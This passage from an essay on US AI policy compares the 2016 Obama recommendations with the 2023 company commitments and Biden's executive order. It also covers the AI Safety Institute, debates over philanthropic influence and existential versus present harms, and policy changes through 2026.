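In Recommendation 12 of the October 2016 report, the Obama White House had asked industry to keep the government informed about its progress on AI. The table compares that request with the two measures of 2023.

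| | Recommendation 12 (2016) | Company commitments (July 2023) | Executive order (October 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would report | The AI industry | Seven companies, later 15 | Developers above the threshold and owners of large clusters |
| What they would report | General progress and approaching milestones | Dangerous abilities and attempts to get round safeguards | Training plans, security, control of weights and test results |
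| Force | A request | A promise | A legal duty |
| Power to block a release | None | None | None |

A company that crossed the threshold only had to file a report, but reaching one of the 2016 milestones had no definite consequence. Biden's threshold had the same weakness as the EU's, because a company with a more efficient training method could build a dangerous model below it without having to tell the government.

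### The US AI Safety Institute

Biden's order directed NIST to write guidelines for testing frontier models but did not mention an institute. Harris announced one in London on 1 November, the first day of the Bletchley summit, and the Commerce Department set it up within NIST.

The institute was to develop tests, evaluate models and publish guidance, but it was not a regulator. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024, while the British taskforce had started with £100 million. Paul Christiano, who had argued with Felten about the intelligence explosion in 2018, became its head of AI safety. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their major new models before and after release. The reporting rules did not give the government this access, so it still depended on the companies' voluntary cooperation to test models directly.

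### Fairness and jobs in the order

Biden wrote that his administration would not tolerate AI that disadvantaged people already denied equal opportunity, and that it would build on the Blueprint and NIST's framework. He told the Justice Department to study AI in policing and the courts, and the housing department to explain how discrimination law applies to software that screens tenants. He also told the Labor Department to publish similar guidance for federal contractors that use AI in hiring.

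In March 2024, Biden's budget office went further with the government's own systems. It told agencies to test any AI that affected people's rights or safety, and to stop using it by December if it did not meet minimum standards, unless they had a waiver or an extension. These rules were much firmer than the council's 2016 request that agencies take "extra care".

Biden wanted workers and unions to have a say in how employers used AI, and he warned against excessive surveillance at work. He asked his economic advisers to report on AI's effects on the labour market, and the Labor Department to report on how well existing programmes could support people who lost their jobs to AI. Obama's staff had already covered both subjects in their December 2016 report, but many of their proposals needed money from Congress, which an executive order could not supply.

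Harris tried to unite the two concerns in her London speech. She acknowledged that AI might endanger humanity, but asked whether a faulty algorithm that removes an older man from his health plan is not "existential for him". This was good politics, but it blurred a real difference, because the man can appeal and the company can fix its software, whereas extinction is irreversible.

### Why policy changed

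The Blueprint and the decision to write a risk framework both came before ChatGPT, so its release can't have prompted them. By the time Biden took office, researchers and journalists had been documenting biased software for years, and on his first day he ordered agencies to work against discrimination.

New capabilities explain the timing of the frontier rules much better. The White House obtained the commitments four months after GPT-4's release and used that model as the threshold for which models they covered. New capabilities therefore explain why officials acted in 2023 rather than 2021, but not why they asked about self-replication, since most people who tried ChatGPT would have thought first of homework, jobs or false information.

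The public warnings probably helped there. They also made it harder to dismiss fears of losing control of AI as ignorance, as the US Chamber of Commerce had in 2016, because some of the people giving the warnings had invented or built the technology. The main demand of the Future of Life Institute's letter was not met. The letter and the July commitments both set their threshold at systems more powerful than GPT-4, though anyone choosing a threshold that spring might have picked the same one.

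Senate hearings came at the right time to influence policy but seem to have mattered less. On 25 July, Dario Amodei, who had spoken at the 2016 Pittsburgh workshop and now ran Anthropic, warned senators that AI might soon help many more people carry out biological attacks. Three months later, Biden's definition listed that danger first, but so had the testing list that companies accepted four days before the hearing. Officials must therefore have heard about it elsewhere, quite possibly from the companies.

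Lobbying explains why the measures were mild better than their subject does. The companies disagreed about licences. Altman favoured them, but Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said they looked "like picking winners". The order does not include them. In July, the companies made promises that many of them were already keeping.

Philanthropic money is the most contested explanation. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), published in *Politico* in October 2023, described how Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, paid for AI policy staff. Through a new non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, it paid the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It had also given Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology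 $97 million in two grants, and in spring 2023 it gave the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises the government, $15.5 million for work on AI and biosecurity.

Jason Matheny, who co-chaired the research plan and founded the Georgetown centre, led White House policy on technology and national security before becoming RAND's president in July 2022, according to the *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023).

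In December 2023 *Politico* reported that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts for the order, especially for the section on safety. RAND said it had only made initial recommendations for some provisions. In 2024 Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, drew on the report in a letter to Matheny and added that the order contained all six recommendations a RAND official had made to Congress. The letter is partisan, and Cruz exaggerates in places. For example, he wrote that the government would monitor every company even considering an AI model, although the threshold exempted nearly all of them.

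Still, even RAND says it contributed to the order's text, which is stronger evidence of influence than anything connecting the order to the October report. RAND's contribution does not show that donors dictated the policy. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* acknowledged the same about Matheny and another White House official with ties to the Georgetown centre. Matheny and a senior RAND researcher both wanted licensing for advanced AI, which Biden did not adopt. The White House had also decided to write an order for its own reasons, and RAND seems to have had a workable draft ready when officials needed one.

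Ideas from 2016 could have reached the order in the same way. Its reporting requirements for companies and leading role for NIST fit the October 2016 report, and Matheny and Amodei had taken part in that year's discussions. But Matheny had written about human extinction in 2007, so his involvement is better evidence that the same group of people remained active than that the report had a lasting influence.

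### Whether extinction crowded out present harms

In 2023 critics argued, much more angrily than Ryan Calo had in 2017, that speculative dangers were drawing attention away from existing harms. After the call for a pause, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that it left out the people whom AI companies were already exploiting. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Bordelon that the focus on speculative dangers was "almost like a caricature of the reality". She feared that it would distract lawmakers from bias, false information, copyright and privacy, and that licences would entrench the largest companies.

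Venkatasubramanian, the Blueprint's co-author, called the fears "speculative science fiction" and asked how likely the predicted disasters were. He also argued that Congress rarely concentrates on technology for long, so supporters of new rules may get only one chance, which a law on the wrong problem could use up.

RAND's spokesperson replied that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risk. Bordelon found a 2022 Open Philanthropy document saying that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophes, but also welcoming a range of views. Lazzaro (2023), in *Fortune*, called the influence covert. This is slightly overstated, since Open Philanthropy listed its grants on its website, but a visitor to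 a senator's office could easily have met a Horizon fellow without knowing who paid the fellow's salary.

Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy answered the point about large companies by arguing that rules for frontier models impose costs on companies with vast resources and spare start-ups that build less dangerous systems. This fairly describes Biden's threshold, because few small companies could afford to train a model with 10^26 operations. The argument is less convincing for licences, which would protect existing companies from any start-up that grew large enough to compete with them.

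The order gives the critics some support. It imposed a new legal duty on companies training very large models, but mostly restated existing law for private employers with biased hiring programs. But this difference may reflect Biden's powers more than his staff's priorities, because a statute let him demand information for national defence and no comparable one let him demand bias tests from employers. The fairness measures for federal agencies also became stronger after the warnings about extinction.

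In 2023, Congress passed neither a frontier safety law nor a general law on algorithmic discrimination. Nobody can tell whether it would have passed a discrimination law if it had heard less about the risk of human extinction from AI, but it had not passed one in earlier years, when hardly anyone in Washington discussed that risk.

There is better evidence about the public. In survey experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States. Reading about AI as a threat to humanity made people worry more about catastrophe but did not make them worry less about bias or false information. This counts against the idea that concern about one risk reduces concern about others, though senators have limited time, so one risk could still displace another on their schedules.

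### After the order

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, hours after returning to office, and that month told officials to review everything agencies had done under it, according to the Federal Register (2025). The reporting duty ended, but NIST's framework and the institute survived, and the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In May 2026 the White House considered requiring government tests and approval before companies could release new models, and a senior economic adviser compared the idea to drug approval, according to the campaign group Encode. Kahn's *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, lobbied against an order that month. On 2 June Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government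 up to 30 days to review frontier models before release. Companies can refuse, and officials cannot block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The administration finished its testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Robles's *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026) reported that on 29 September the White House announced another order, on "super intelligence", and an accord with the industry, and that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. In late 2026 the federal government therefore relies mainly on the voluntary cooperation that the council asked for in 2016, although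 models are far more capable and the government now has an institute that can test them.
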